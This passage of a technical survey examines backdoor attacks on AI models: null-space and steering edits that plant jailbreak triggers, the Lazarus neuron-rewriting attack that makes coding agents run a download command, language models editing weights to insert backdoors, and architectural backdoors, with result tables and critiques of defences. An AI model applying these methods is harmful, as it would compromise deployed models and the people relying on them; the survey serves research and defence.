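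A layer with two neurons makes this easy to picture. Suppose that the keys of all clean inputs lie on one line, as multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The null space is then the line at right angles to it, through $(0.8, -0.6)$. The trigger's key is $(1, 0)$, which lies on neither line, but 0.8 of it points along the null space. The edit measures only that part and scales it so that the trigger gets exactly one full steering vector:

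| Input | Key | Part along the null space | Share of the steering vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0% |
| Clean text, neurons firing twice as strongly | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0% |
| Trigger | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 100% |
| Text slightly unlike the clean examples | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.06 | 7.5% |
| Text very unlike the clean examples | (0, 1) | −0.6 | −75% |

The null-space constraint is a stricter version of the protection in ROME. In the earlier example with the same trigger key, ROME's record of ordinary keys cut the overlap of $(0.6, 0.8)$ to 0.09, while the constraint cuts it to zero. Rare inputs are again disturbed more, with the overlap of $(0, 1)$ going from −64% to −75%.

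The guarantee therefore covers only the inputs used to compute the null space. Yin and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary prompts and 256 harmful ones, and they acknowledge that real inputs may differ from these. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit's null space also comes from one fixed sample.

The guarantee is only approximate, even on the reference prompts. A large set of real texts uses nearly every direction at least a little, so Yin and colleagues treat the least-used directions as empty. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes the equivalent threshold in AlphaEdit. Raising this threshold lets the edit use more directions but leaves fewer protected.

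The attacker also needs a trigger whose key differs enough from ordinary keys. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that projecting an edit onto the null space weakens it when its key shares a large component with common keys. In the two-neuron picture, a trigger at $(0.65, 0.76)$ has only 0.064 of its key along the null space. Amplifying the signal enough to give that trigger a full steering vector would also give the harmless text at $(0.6, 0.7)$ 94% of one.

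Yin and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to test what happens without the constraint. They ran the test on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a rubric for scoring whether the answers are useful.

| Version | ASR | Success without the trigger | Ordinary ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| SteerEdit without the null-space constraint | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |

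Without the constraint, the trigger makes almost no difference, so the edit is no longer a backdoor. But this comparison overstates the need for the null space, because removing it leaves SteerEdit with no protection for clean inputs. Two rival methods that use ROME's softer protection had nearly the same success rates without the trigger on this model, at 2.1% and 2.4%. The model retained 70.1% and 95.7% of its ordinary ability after these edits, so the main benefit of the stricter constraint may be that it does less damage to that ability.

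SteerEdit's false triggering is higher on Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that a model should refuse. The success rate without the trigger rose from 17.8% in the unmodified Llama-3 to 25.4% after the edit.

### Why a model agrees and then refuses

The two rival methods aim at agreeing words. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, adapt ROME so that the trigger leads to any of several agreeing openings instead of one fixed word. They call this JailbreakEdit, and a basic version took 15.64 seconds on a 7-billion-weight model. They tested it on 1,174 harmful requests from three sets:

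| Model | Unmodified | Edited, without the trigger | Edited, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.1% | 10.9% | 62.9% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 21.5% | 19.9% | 76.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39.5% | 47.5% | 86.8% |

Vicuna had the highest success rate, but it already complied with two in five requests before the edit. The backdoor increased compliance less in Vicuna than in either of the other two models, and it also had more effect on inputs without the trigger.

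The trigger can also leak into the model's answers. When Chen and colleagues used "Descartes" as the trigger on the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model, the word appeared in 21.5% of answers, while a meaningless two-letter trigger never appeared. This gives the attacker another reason to avoid ordinary words, besides the difficulty BadEdit had with them.

Chen and colleagues noticed that some edited models started to follow a request and then refused to continue. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this "safety fallback" in *DualEdit*. It happens because an edit that makes "Sure" likely affects only the first word, while the model's safety training still affects all the later ones. Jiang and colleagues plotted the probability of refusal words over the course of an answer and found spikes in the middle, well after the model had started to comply.

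A model can reverse itself without openly refusing. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model edited with JailbreakEdit agreed to a request for ways to provoke hate crimes, then gave advice on avoiding provoking them. A keyword check on the first few words would have counted this as a successful attack.

There are two explanations for why the trigger loses its influence, and both may be right. Chen and colleagues found more of these inconsistent answers when the model's attention heads gave the trigger too little weight. Yin and colleagues think the edit has the wrong target, because an edit aimed at a word doesn't change the internal difference between refusing and complying. A steering direction acts on that difference directly, so its effect should last longer.

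DualEdit still works with words, but it tries to make refusals less likely as well as agreement more likely. Jiang and colleagues report that an edit takes about a minute on average. On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three sets of requests, the backdoor succeeded between 59% and 88% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B and a set of requests called Misuse, an older method reached 61.3% and DualEdit 59.1%, although Jiang and colleagues write that DualEdit beat every other editing method on every model and set of requests.

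The fallback rates are harder to interpret. For DualEdit on Llama-2-7B with the Misuse test set, the success rate is 81.6% and the fallback rate is 37.6%. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the answers must have counted as both successes and fallbacks. On another test set, the unmodified model has a fallback rate of 95.6%. It can hardly have begun nearly every answer by agreeing, so the measure probably includes plain refusals.

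Yin and colleagues define fallback differently, as the gap between the share of answers that start by agreeing and the share that the StrongREJECT rubric counts as successes. They re-ran the other methods with this measure:

| Model | Edit | ASR | Success without the trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakEdit | 38.5% | 1.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | DualEdit | 60.1% | 1.4% | 29.9% |
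| Llama-2-7B | SteerEdit | 60.0% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | JailbreakEdit | 26.7% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | DualEdit | 37.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JailbreakEdit | 30.2% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DualEdit | 39.9% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SteerEdit | 45.7% | 6.3% | 11.1% |

The unmodified models succeeded on at most 6% of these requests, so nearly all the success with the trigger comes from the edits. On Llama-3, SteerEdit clearly does better than DualEdit, succeeding more often and falling back less. On Llama-2, the two tie on success rate, and SteerEdit falls back less only because fewer of its answers started by agreeing. That share, which is the sum of the success and fallback rates, is 74% for SteerEdit and 90% for DualEdit.

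On the other three test sets, SteerEdit succeeded between 53% and 85% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data did better than SteerEdit in three of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and it usually left the model safer when the trigger was absent. So an attacker who has the resources to fine-tune a model won't necessarily get a more reliable backdoor by editing it instead.

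The results of these comparisons also depend heavily on who runs them. For DualEdit on Qwen2.5-7B with the Do-Not-Answer requests, Jiang and colleagues report 74.5%, while Yin and colleagues report 35.4%. The stricter rubric probably explains part of the difference. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

### How concentrated a backdoor is

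If adding one vector can switch on a behaviour, the backdoor might depend on only a small part of the model, which a defender could then remove. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for that part in backdoors planted by LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They studied three types of backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: one changed the label of news stories, one produced a fixed refusal message, and one made the model comply with harmful requests.

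They first recorded each attention head's average output on triggered inputs. To rank the heads, they ran the model on clean inputs, replaced one head's output at a time with its triggered average, and measured how much more likely the target output became. They then switched off the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total. They also summed those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector", which they added to the residual stream on clean inputs or subtracted on triggered ones.

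| Model | Backdoor | ASR | ASR with 32 heads off | ASR with the vector subtracted | Success on clean inputs with the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | News label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
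| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Removing about 3% of the heads cuts the success rate by over 90% for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2. For the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, the cut is 9%. The abstract of Yu and colleagues' paper reports the cut of over 90% without limiting it to those two backdoors, and so does the abstract of a 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

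The vector works better than removing heads in nearly every case, and vectors made from randomly chosen heads did very little, so the original vector captures something specific to the backdoor. But the table shows only the result from the best layer for each backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the layer this way, and couldn't compute the vector either, because it comes from triggered inputs.

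Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell triggered from clean inputs by their activations, and these were right 90% to 100% of the time from the first layer on. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor mechanism than it sounds, because a classifier could probably do the same in an unmodified model, where adding a phrase to the input also changes the activations.

An independent reproduction, *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, got similar raw numbers for the fixed-refusal backdoor but concluded that they greatly overstated how well it had been removed. The original test counted the backdoor as gone whenever the exact refusal message was missing. With 32 heads switched off, Llama-2 gave that message on 65% of triggered inputs, but many of its other answers were rewordings such as "We are sorry". When every refusal was counted, the backdoor still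 worked about 99% of the time.

Subtracting the vector helped, but less than the original figures suggest. The reproduction counted how many answers became good again, relative to how many the model got right without the trigger. By that measure, subtracting the vector removed 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 instead of 95%, and 28% in Qwen2.5 instead of 75%. The best layer in Llama-2 also changed, with subtraction at layer 11 producing ten times as many good answers as at layer 20, which had looked best in the original test. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the author's on 91% of a hand-checked sample.

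Other studies find the important parts elsewhere. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that in toy models with 338,000 weights, the MLP layers mattered most, and the attention heads could stay as they were in the clean model. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single head in certain critical layers lowered success by 38% to 60%, far more than any one head did in most of the tests by Yu and colleagues. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that in rankings like theirs, a component near the end of a model can score highly because it helps write the target output, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

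The evidence suggests that a single direction can often carry much of the signal that a trigger is present. The components that produce and use this signal can be more spread out, and their location seems to depend on the model, the target output and perhaps how the attacker planted the backdoor. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader claim that "a backdoor sits in 3% of the heads".

The model also uses some of these parts for normal output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with 1 to 24 billion weights in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. If the two lists are equally long, the reported overlap means that they share roughly 30% to 60% of their heads. Removing such heads would probably harm normal output too. In the reproduction,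 switching off more heads made both models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger.

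## Rewriting a handful of neurons

A steering direction can make a model comply, but it can't make the model write an exact line of text, such as a command for an agent. Edits like BadEdit and MEGen seem to become less reliable as the target text gets longer. Lazarus, a method from Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft, instead gives each token of the command its own neuron.

A command of $P$ tokens therefore takes about $P$ neurons. This limits the attacker to short commands, but a short command can fetch and run a longer program. The possible damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

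### Neurons the model can spare

The attacker first needs a set of dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if switching them all off together barely changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. Neurons in a dormant set can still fire often.

The researchers found many neurons that they could switch off with little effect on a model's output. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, they switched off 128 of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last MLP layer. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The average stayed below 0.001 in both this model and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which means the probability of any group of next tokens shifts by at most 2.2 percentage points on average.

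Zeng and colleagues note that researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers in 2020 and 2022 by editing weights by hand, without poisoned data or retraining. A 2025 attack called BadMoE similarly used spare capacity. It targeted models made of many "expert" modules and hid the backdoor in modules the model rarely uses.

Lazarus edits only the last MLP layer. By that point, the residual stream contains detailed information about the context, which makes the trigger easier to recognise, and a neuron's output feeds almost directly into the token scores. No later layer can dilute the edit. Such dilution was one suggested reason for BadEdit's failures on newer models.

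Each chosen neuron gets a new pattern to recognise and a new vector to add. The pattern combines the trigger with the part of the command that the model has already written. For a command of three tokens, the sequence looks like this:

| Context so far | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Off | Off | Off | The model's normal choice |
| Trigger | On | Off | Off | Token 1 of the command |
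| Trigger, token 1 | Off | On | Off | Token 2 |
| Trigger, tokens 1 and 2 | Off | Off | On | Token 3 |

Every token the model writes changes the context, and the new context sets off the next neuron.

### Why the gate stays shut

In the MLP formula given earlier, a neuron's activation is $a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)$, where $h$ is the rescaled residual stream. Zeng and colleagues' mathematical version of Lazarus makes the patterns $g_n$ and $u_n$ the same. Both products then equal a single score $z$, and the activation becomes

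$$a = z \cdot \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z^2}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This can't be negative. If the attacker changed only $g_n$, the other product might be negative when the gate opened, in which case the neuron would lower its token's score instead of raising it.

| Score $z$ | −10 | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation $a$ | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0 | 3.5 | 25 | 100 |

The activation at $z = 10$ is about 22,000 times the activation at $z = -10$. If each unit of activation raises the target token's score by 0.5, a triggered input with $z = 10$ raises it by 50, enough to put it above almost any other token. An ordinary input with $z = -10$ raises it by about 0.002, which multiplies the token's odds by 1.002.

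ROME has no such gate, so an input with 60% of the trigger's overlap gets 60% of the change. With the gate, an input with 60% of the trigger's score gets 36% of the effect, and an input with a negative score gets almost none.

Even a small activation on ordinary inputs can matter. At $z = -2$, the activation is 0.48, close to its maximum for negative scores. If the target token needs a larger boost and the attacker makes the output vector ten times larger, an ordinary input at $z = -2$ multiplies the token's odds by about 11.

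Scaling up the pattern can fix this. Doubling it changes a score of −5 to −10, which cuts the activation from 0.17 to 0.005. It also changes a score of 5 to 10, which raises the activation from 25 to 100. But this only helps if ordinary inputs already have negative scores. An ordinary input with a score of 1 has an activation of 0.73, and doubling the pattern raises that to 3.5.

### What the theorem guarantees

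Zeng and colleagues prove that an edit of this kind exists under certain conditions. To force the command at all, they need two assumptions:

- The model's internal states at the $P$ positions of the command are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- Each token of the command can win. For a few tokens in some vocabularies, no residual stream would ever give them the highest score.

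Then $P$ neurons are enough to make the model write the whole command, provided it always picks the highest-scoring token. The proof also requires separability to keep ordinary behaviour intact. For each position in the command, there must be a pattern that scores above zero there and below zero at every other position and on every ordinary input in the attacker's sample. The attacker can then scale up the patterns until the new neurons have as little effect as desired on the sampled inputs. The remaining effect comes from losing the neurons' old function, and it is small because they were dormant.

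The guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, and it limits the average change in probabilities. It doesn't rule out the command appearing by accident elsewhere. The theorem shows that $P$ neurons are enough, but proving that the attacker needs that many takes a further assumption, which Zeng and colleagues call strong.

Separability is the assumption most in doubt, so they tested it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for one flat boundary between two groups of activations. They applied the probes to the residual stream just before the last MLP layer in three unedited models: Nemotron, Qwen and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Some triggers were a phrase in the user's request, and others were a string that appeared while the agent worked, in its own text or in a tool's output. The probes distinguished triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96% accuracy in every case.

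This supports the doubt raised earlier about Yu and colleagues' probes, because an unedited model also carries the information that a trigger is present. A Lazarus attacker only has to connect neurons that already respond to the trigger, without training the model to detect it.

But the probes test a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. The theorem requires a boundary that passes through the origin, while a probe's boundary can lie anywhere. The probes also didn't have to distinguish between positions in the command, and an accuracy of 96% means that some contexts fell on the wrong side of the boundary.

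Some of the probes' accuracy came from the text before the trigger. For triggers that came up during the agent's work, Zeng and colleagues picked strings that occurred naturally in about half of its tasks, such as "django", the name of a web framework. Probes retrained on only the text before the trigger still did better than chance, presumably because work on Django projects looks different from other work. A rewritten neuron could likewise respond partly to a topic instead of the exact word.

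### Tests on three models

Zeng and colleagues usually recorded the first two steps of the models' work on programming and command-line tasks. They added maths, science and general-knowledge questions as further ordinary text. The target output was a harmless command that prints a marker. After calculating the edit, they refined it with 500 steps of training that changed only the chosen neurons. The abstract's description of Lazarus as working "without model training" is therefore true only of the rest of the model.

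These are the results for triggers that come up during the work:

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | ASR | False-trigger rate | KL divergence on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

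For Nemotron, extra data hardly affects the success rate, but it brings ordinary predictions much closer to the original model's. For Qwen, the extra data mostly raises the success rate.

The attack needs more data than the 23 examples, seven with the trigger and 16 without, though its overhead is still low. The attacker had already used a much larger set of ordinary conversations to find the dormant neurons, 1,608 of them for Nemotron. Zeng and colleagues also chose the training settings on a separate validation set half the size of the full training set.

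Nemotron also had the easier test. All of its agent conversations came from a single agent program, whereas Qwen's training conversations came from two programs and its test added a third. The edit to Qwen succeeded 98% of the time on validation data from the original two programs, compared with 84% in the test. The added program therefore probably explains much of the gap between the two models. An attacker who doesn't know which agent program the victim uses should expect a result closer to Qwen's.

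The success rates in the table come from recorded conversations, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step. A later section examines this method. Zeng and colleagues also let the edited Nemotron model write freely, and the backdoor still worked 98.9% of the time when the trigger was a phrase in the request and 98.7% of the time when it was a string that came up during the work.

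With the second kind of trigger, however, free writing produced the command in 0.14% of conversations that didn't contain the trigger, or about 3 out of 2,169. The paper's claim of no observed leakage applies only to the recorded conversations. Finding no leaks in a sample of that size isn't strong evidence that the rate is zero, because a true rate of one in a thousand would produce no leaks about one time in nine.

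A zero false-trigger rate doesn't show that the model behaves normally either. Before refinement, the edit to Nemotron gave a KL divergence of 2.8 on ordinary text, over a thousand times the refined figure, so the model's predictions there must have changed a great deal. Its measured false-trigger rate was also zero, because it never produced the whole command without the trigger.

The attack doesn't depend on careful tuning. Zeng and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings for each model and type of trigger, 108 in total, and every one succeeded at least 90% of the time on the validation data. The attack also doesn't need the construction in the proof, because a few hundred training steps on a few spare neurons are often enough. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the calculated starting point and trained the chosen neurons from their original weights, the success rate on new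 tasks was between 78% and 98% for Qwen and Nemotron.

Ordinary performance dropped slightly. Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen on two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
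| Edited, trigger during the work | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

The drop on Terminal-Bench is four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, so it could be due to chance. Someone who ran these benchmarks on a downloaded copy would have little reason to suspect tampering.

### Commands an agent would run

The main tests counted a success when the bare command appeared in the model's text, but each agent program requires the command in its own format. A harder test on Qwen counted only commands with all the formatting the program requires. For this test, Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit on examples in 15 formats, which required changing 60 neurons.

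| Agent program | Format used in training | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 74.8% |
| swe-agent | No | 40.0% |
| terminus-2 | Yes | 26.2% |

The 40% on an unfamiliar format means that the neurons hadn't simply memorised one string per program. The low figure for terminus-2 is mostly due to formatting. In 88 of the 96 failures, the model got every token of the command right but made a mistake elsewhere, for example in a closing bracket. These were predictions on recorded text, so nobody knows how many of the flawed outputs a real program would have run.

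The claim that fewer than ten neurons can control an agent therefore combines two different results. Editing six or seven neurons reliably produced a short piece of text. Producing commands in the formats of several programs required 60 neurons and worked much less often. An attacker who targets one known program would need fewer, and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration with ten. In it, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, had an edited Nemotron agent repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, until a "connection refused" error triggered the backdoor and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. This shows that the whole chain can work, but a single demonstration isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

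### Discovery and disclosure

Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.5, "autonomously" found the core idea in February 2026. According to TechRadar, Papailiopoulos had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. The agent found dormant neurons, worked out that an attacker could edit them one by one and chain them to produce several tokens, and improved the attack over several experiments.

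That still matters for how much effort such attacks take. So far, this report has covered the data, computing time and memory that an attacker needs to insert a backdoor with an existing method. Developing a method used to take specialists, but here a commercial coding agent did much of that work.

The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and other organisations about the technique, then spent months on theory, tests and defences before publishing in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Zeng and colleagues found that a scan can often detect the unusual weights that the edits leave, which a later section covers.

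An attacker needs write access to the weights. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so models that a company builds for itself are exposed too. Uploading an altered copy of an open model is easier. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J repeat one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the edited model to the model hub Hugging Face. The model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

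In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, agrees that the research warrants preparation but objects that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". The test results partly support him. There is strong evidence that an attacker can plant the text, but the only evidence about complete attacks on working agents comes from the demonstration and the format test.

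### Language models that edit weights directly

Claude Code helped design a procedure that still has to run the target model to record its internal activity. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked whether a general-purpose language model could plant a backdoor just by reading and changing the target model's weights. They gave the language model the weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor, but no examples of the task. It could not run the target model or compute gradients, which ordinary training uses to determine which way to adjust each weight. They tested the edited models afterwards but didn't give the language model the results.

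They compared five editors on three models that had already been trained normally. In a small network for handwritten digits, the edit had to make the network classify any digit with a white patch in the corner as 0. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, it had to make the model label photographs with such a patch as aeroplanes. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, it had to make the model classify any news story ending in the word "flag" as Sports.

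| Editor | ASR, digits | Weights changed, digits | ASR, photos | Clean accuracy, photos | ASR, news | Clean accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 0 | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 6 | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 913 | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi | 100% | 1,052 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 8,475 | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
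| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1,179 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

All five succeeded on the digits, and clean accuracy there stayed at 94.99% every time. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets.

The attack changed only six of about 235,000 weights, but its target was an easy one. The corners of these digit images are nearly always black, so the weights connected to the corner pixels have almost no effect on how the model classifies ordinary digits. Those weights are probably spare for much the same reason as a dormant neuron, and the trigger is placed in those same corner pixels.

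Changing fewer weights didn't make an edit harder to notice. On the photographs, DeepSeek's edit changed 29,769 weights, the fewest of the four successful edits, but it made the classifier label 24.4% of other photographs without the patch as aeroplanes. With Astra's edit, which changed 83,407 weights, the rate was 1.8%.

Wang and colleagues' news result does not show that a language model can write an exact command, or a behaviour such as compliance, into the weights of a model large enough to run an agent. The target has less than 2% as many weights as the Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues edited. It generated no text, and Wang and colleagues took whichever of four labels it gave the highest probability. The trigger always came at the end of the story, at a fixed distance from the point where the model scored the labels. In its notes on one of its edits, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed using this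 fixed position to recognise the trigger. The backdoor might therefore fail if the trigger appeared elsewhere in a story, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

An attacker also can't use the table to estimate how often a request would succeed, because it covers only the edited models that Wang and colleagues had available, and they lack complete records of attempts that failed or that the editor refused. On a second try, Astra might fail and one of the others might succeed.

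It is also unclear whether these edits take few computing resources. Wang and colleagues measured graphics-card memory for ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, which needed 11.6 GB for the news model, but give no comparable figure for the language-model edits. Fine-tuning also reached 100% on the news task, with clean accuracy of 94.0%, about the same as after Astra's edit. Using a language model most clearly saves data and expertise, since the attacker needs no examples of the task and only has to describe the backdoor.

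## Adding a trigger check to the model's computation graph

Lazarus and the earlier weight edits change a model's numbers but leave its operations alone. An architectural backdoor changes the operations instead. The attacker adds a few of them to the computation graph, some to check the input for the trigger and the rest to redirect the computation when the check succeeds. A simple version is

$$h' = h + T(x)\,s$$

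Here $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, $s$ is the vector the attacker wants to add, and $T(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Without the trigger, the model adds zero, so its output is the same as the original model's. Weight edits rarely leave all trigger-free inputs unaffected, because those that partly resemble the trigger often get part of the change. The drawback for the attacker is that the added operations are in the model file, where a defender can find them, and they run every time the model does.

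### From a checkerboard to any trigger

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov et al., 2022) introduced the idea with small image classifiers. The trigger was a checkerboard of nine black and white pixels in the corner of the image. The attack added a connection from the image straight to a layer near the end of the network. Operations along this connection produce a large number where black and white pixels sit close together and almost zero elsewhere. The large number swamps the layer's normal values.

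On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best of 50 backdoored models labelled 80.2% of clean images correctly but only 10.0% of triggered ones, which is no better than guessing. An ordinary model scored 81.4% on clean images and 77.8% on triggered ones. The attack was untargeted, meaning the attacker couldn't make the model favour a particular label, because the attacker couldn't know what weights the victim would train later and the extra signal reached every class in the same way.

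*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can check a model's input for any fixed pattern and force a chosen label when it appears. The attacker builds logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) out of ordinary operations such as subtraction and taking a number's sign, chains them into the check, and uses the result to push the chosen label's score above the rest. A defender can't simply ban these operations, because ordinary models use them too. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic gate with just four operations.

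They sorted the possible designs into 12 types, half of them targeted, and tested each on CIFAR-10. All 12 worked on every triggered image without reducing accuracy on clean images. Eleven types made the model 3.5% to 8% slower, and the twelfth made it more than 100 times slower. The slowdown would probably be smaller in a large language model, because the check stays about the same size while the rest of the model grows. These tests all used the checkerboard again, so the claim that any trigger will work is supported more by the logic of the gates than by experiments.

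### Why retraining need not remove it

Training adjusts a model's weights, and the trigger check has none, so retraining doesn't remove it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this by resetting all the weights in three backdoored classifiers and training them from scratch to recognise celebrities. Two of the backdoors, including a BadNets-style one, had been in the weights, and both disappeared. The third, an architectural backdoor, still cut accuracy to the level of guessing. In one example, the trigger made the model label every face as Will Smith.

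Retraining can still defeat a badly made check. If the check responds even slightly to ordinary images, it disturbs the model during training, and training may adjust the weights to cancel out the effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran an automatic search for backdoored architectures, and nearly all the backdoors it found stopped working after a few training passes through new data. Langford and colleagues avoid this with a check that outputs exactly zero on clean inputs. When they trained backdoored and clean models from the same random starting weights, the final weights were identical to the last bit because the training data never activated the check.

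A defender can also add new trainable layers before the model's input and after its output. Langford and colleagues found that even simple layers can distort the trigger before it reaches the check, with a small loss of accuracy.

The guarantee that the backdoor survives retraining also depends on what the check takes as input. A pattern of pixels doesn't depend on the model's weights, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning does change the model's internal activity, so a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern in that activity could stop working.

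### Whether reviewers notice

An architectural backdoor can also use a steering direction. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added such a backdoor to models that answer questions about pictures. They calculated the direction from 32 pairs of prompts, each with one request the model refused and one harmless one. When the trigger appeared in the question, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights refused to answer harmless questions 98.7% to 100% of the time. They report that accuracy without the trigger didn't change. But their trigger was the word "image", which almost any tester would type, so a real backdoor would need a rarer word to stay hidden.

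Reviewers can inspect the code that defines such a model, but they often miss the extra operations. Langford and colleagues gave 11 machine-learning students and researchers two minutes per model and warned them about possible backdoors. The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored models and suspected harmless parts in 10 of 25 reviews of clean ones.

Briglia and colleagues ran a similar test with 14 practitioners, who compared a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models. Before the warning, nobody raised a security concern, and 10 of the 14 preferred the backdoored file for one of the models. After the warning, they had five more minutes, and one person found one of the two backdoors. Both studies are too small to give reliable rates. Reviewers with a trusted reference copy could use an automatic comparison to go straight to the added lines, which were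 1% to 1.5% of the file.

Briglia and colleagues also tried to catch the backdoor while the model runs. Their detector measures how much the model's internal activity changes from each layer to the next, because an added vector can disturb the usual pattern. It flagged all 500 triggered prompts in the refusal attack and raised false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. On an image-search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs with 9.9% false alarms. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such tools are hard to compare because no mainstream benchmark has labelled examples of architectural backdoors.

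### Several users in one batch

In the attacks above, the trigger and the altered output belong to the same request. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a backdoor that lets one user's request interfere with another's.

The attack exploits batched inference. Running a model on one request at a time wastes much of a graphics card's capacity, so a server usually collects requests from several users into a batch, runs the model once on all of them and splits up the results. Inside the model, each user's data has its own row in a table of numbers, and the rows should never mix. Attention heads move information between the words of one user's text, but not between users. This separation depends entirely on the operations in the graph, so an attacker who can add operations can break it.

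The attacker first has to get the altered model onto a server that other people use, then sends it a request containing the trigger. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone isn't exposed to this attack, because nobody else's request is in the batch. Küchler and colleagues describe three versions:

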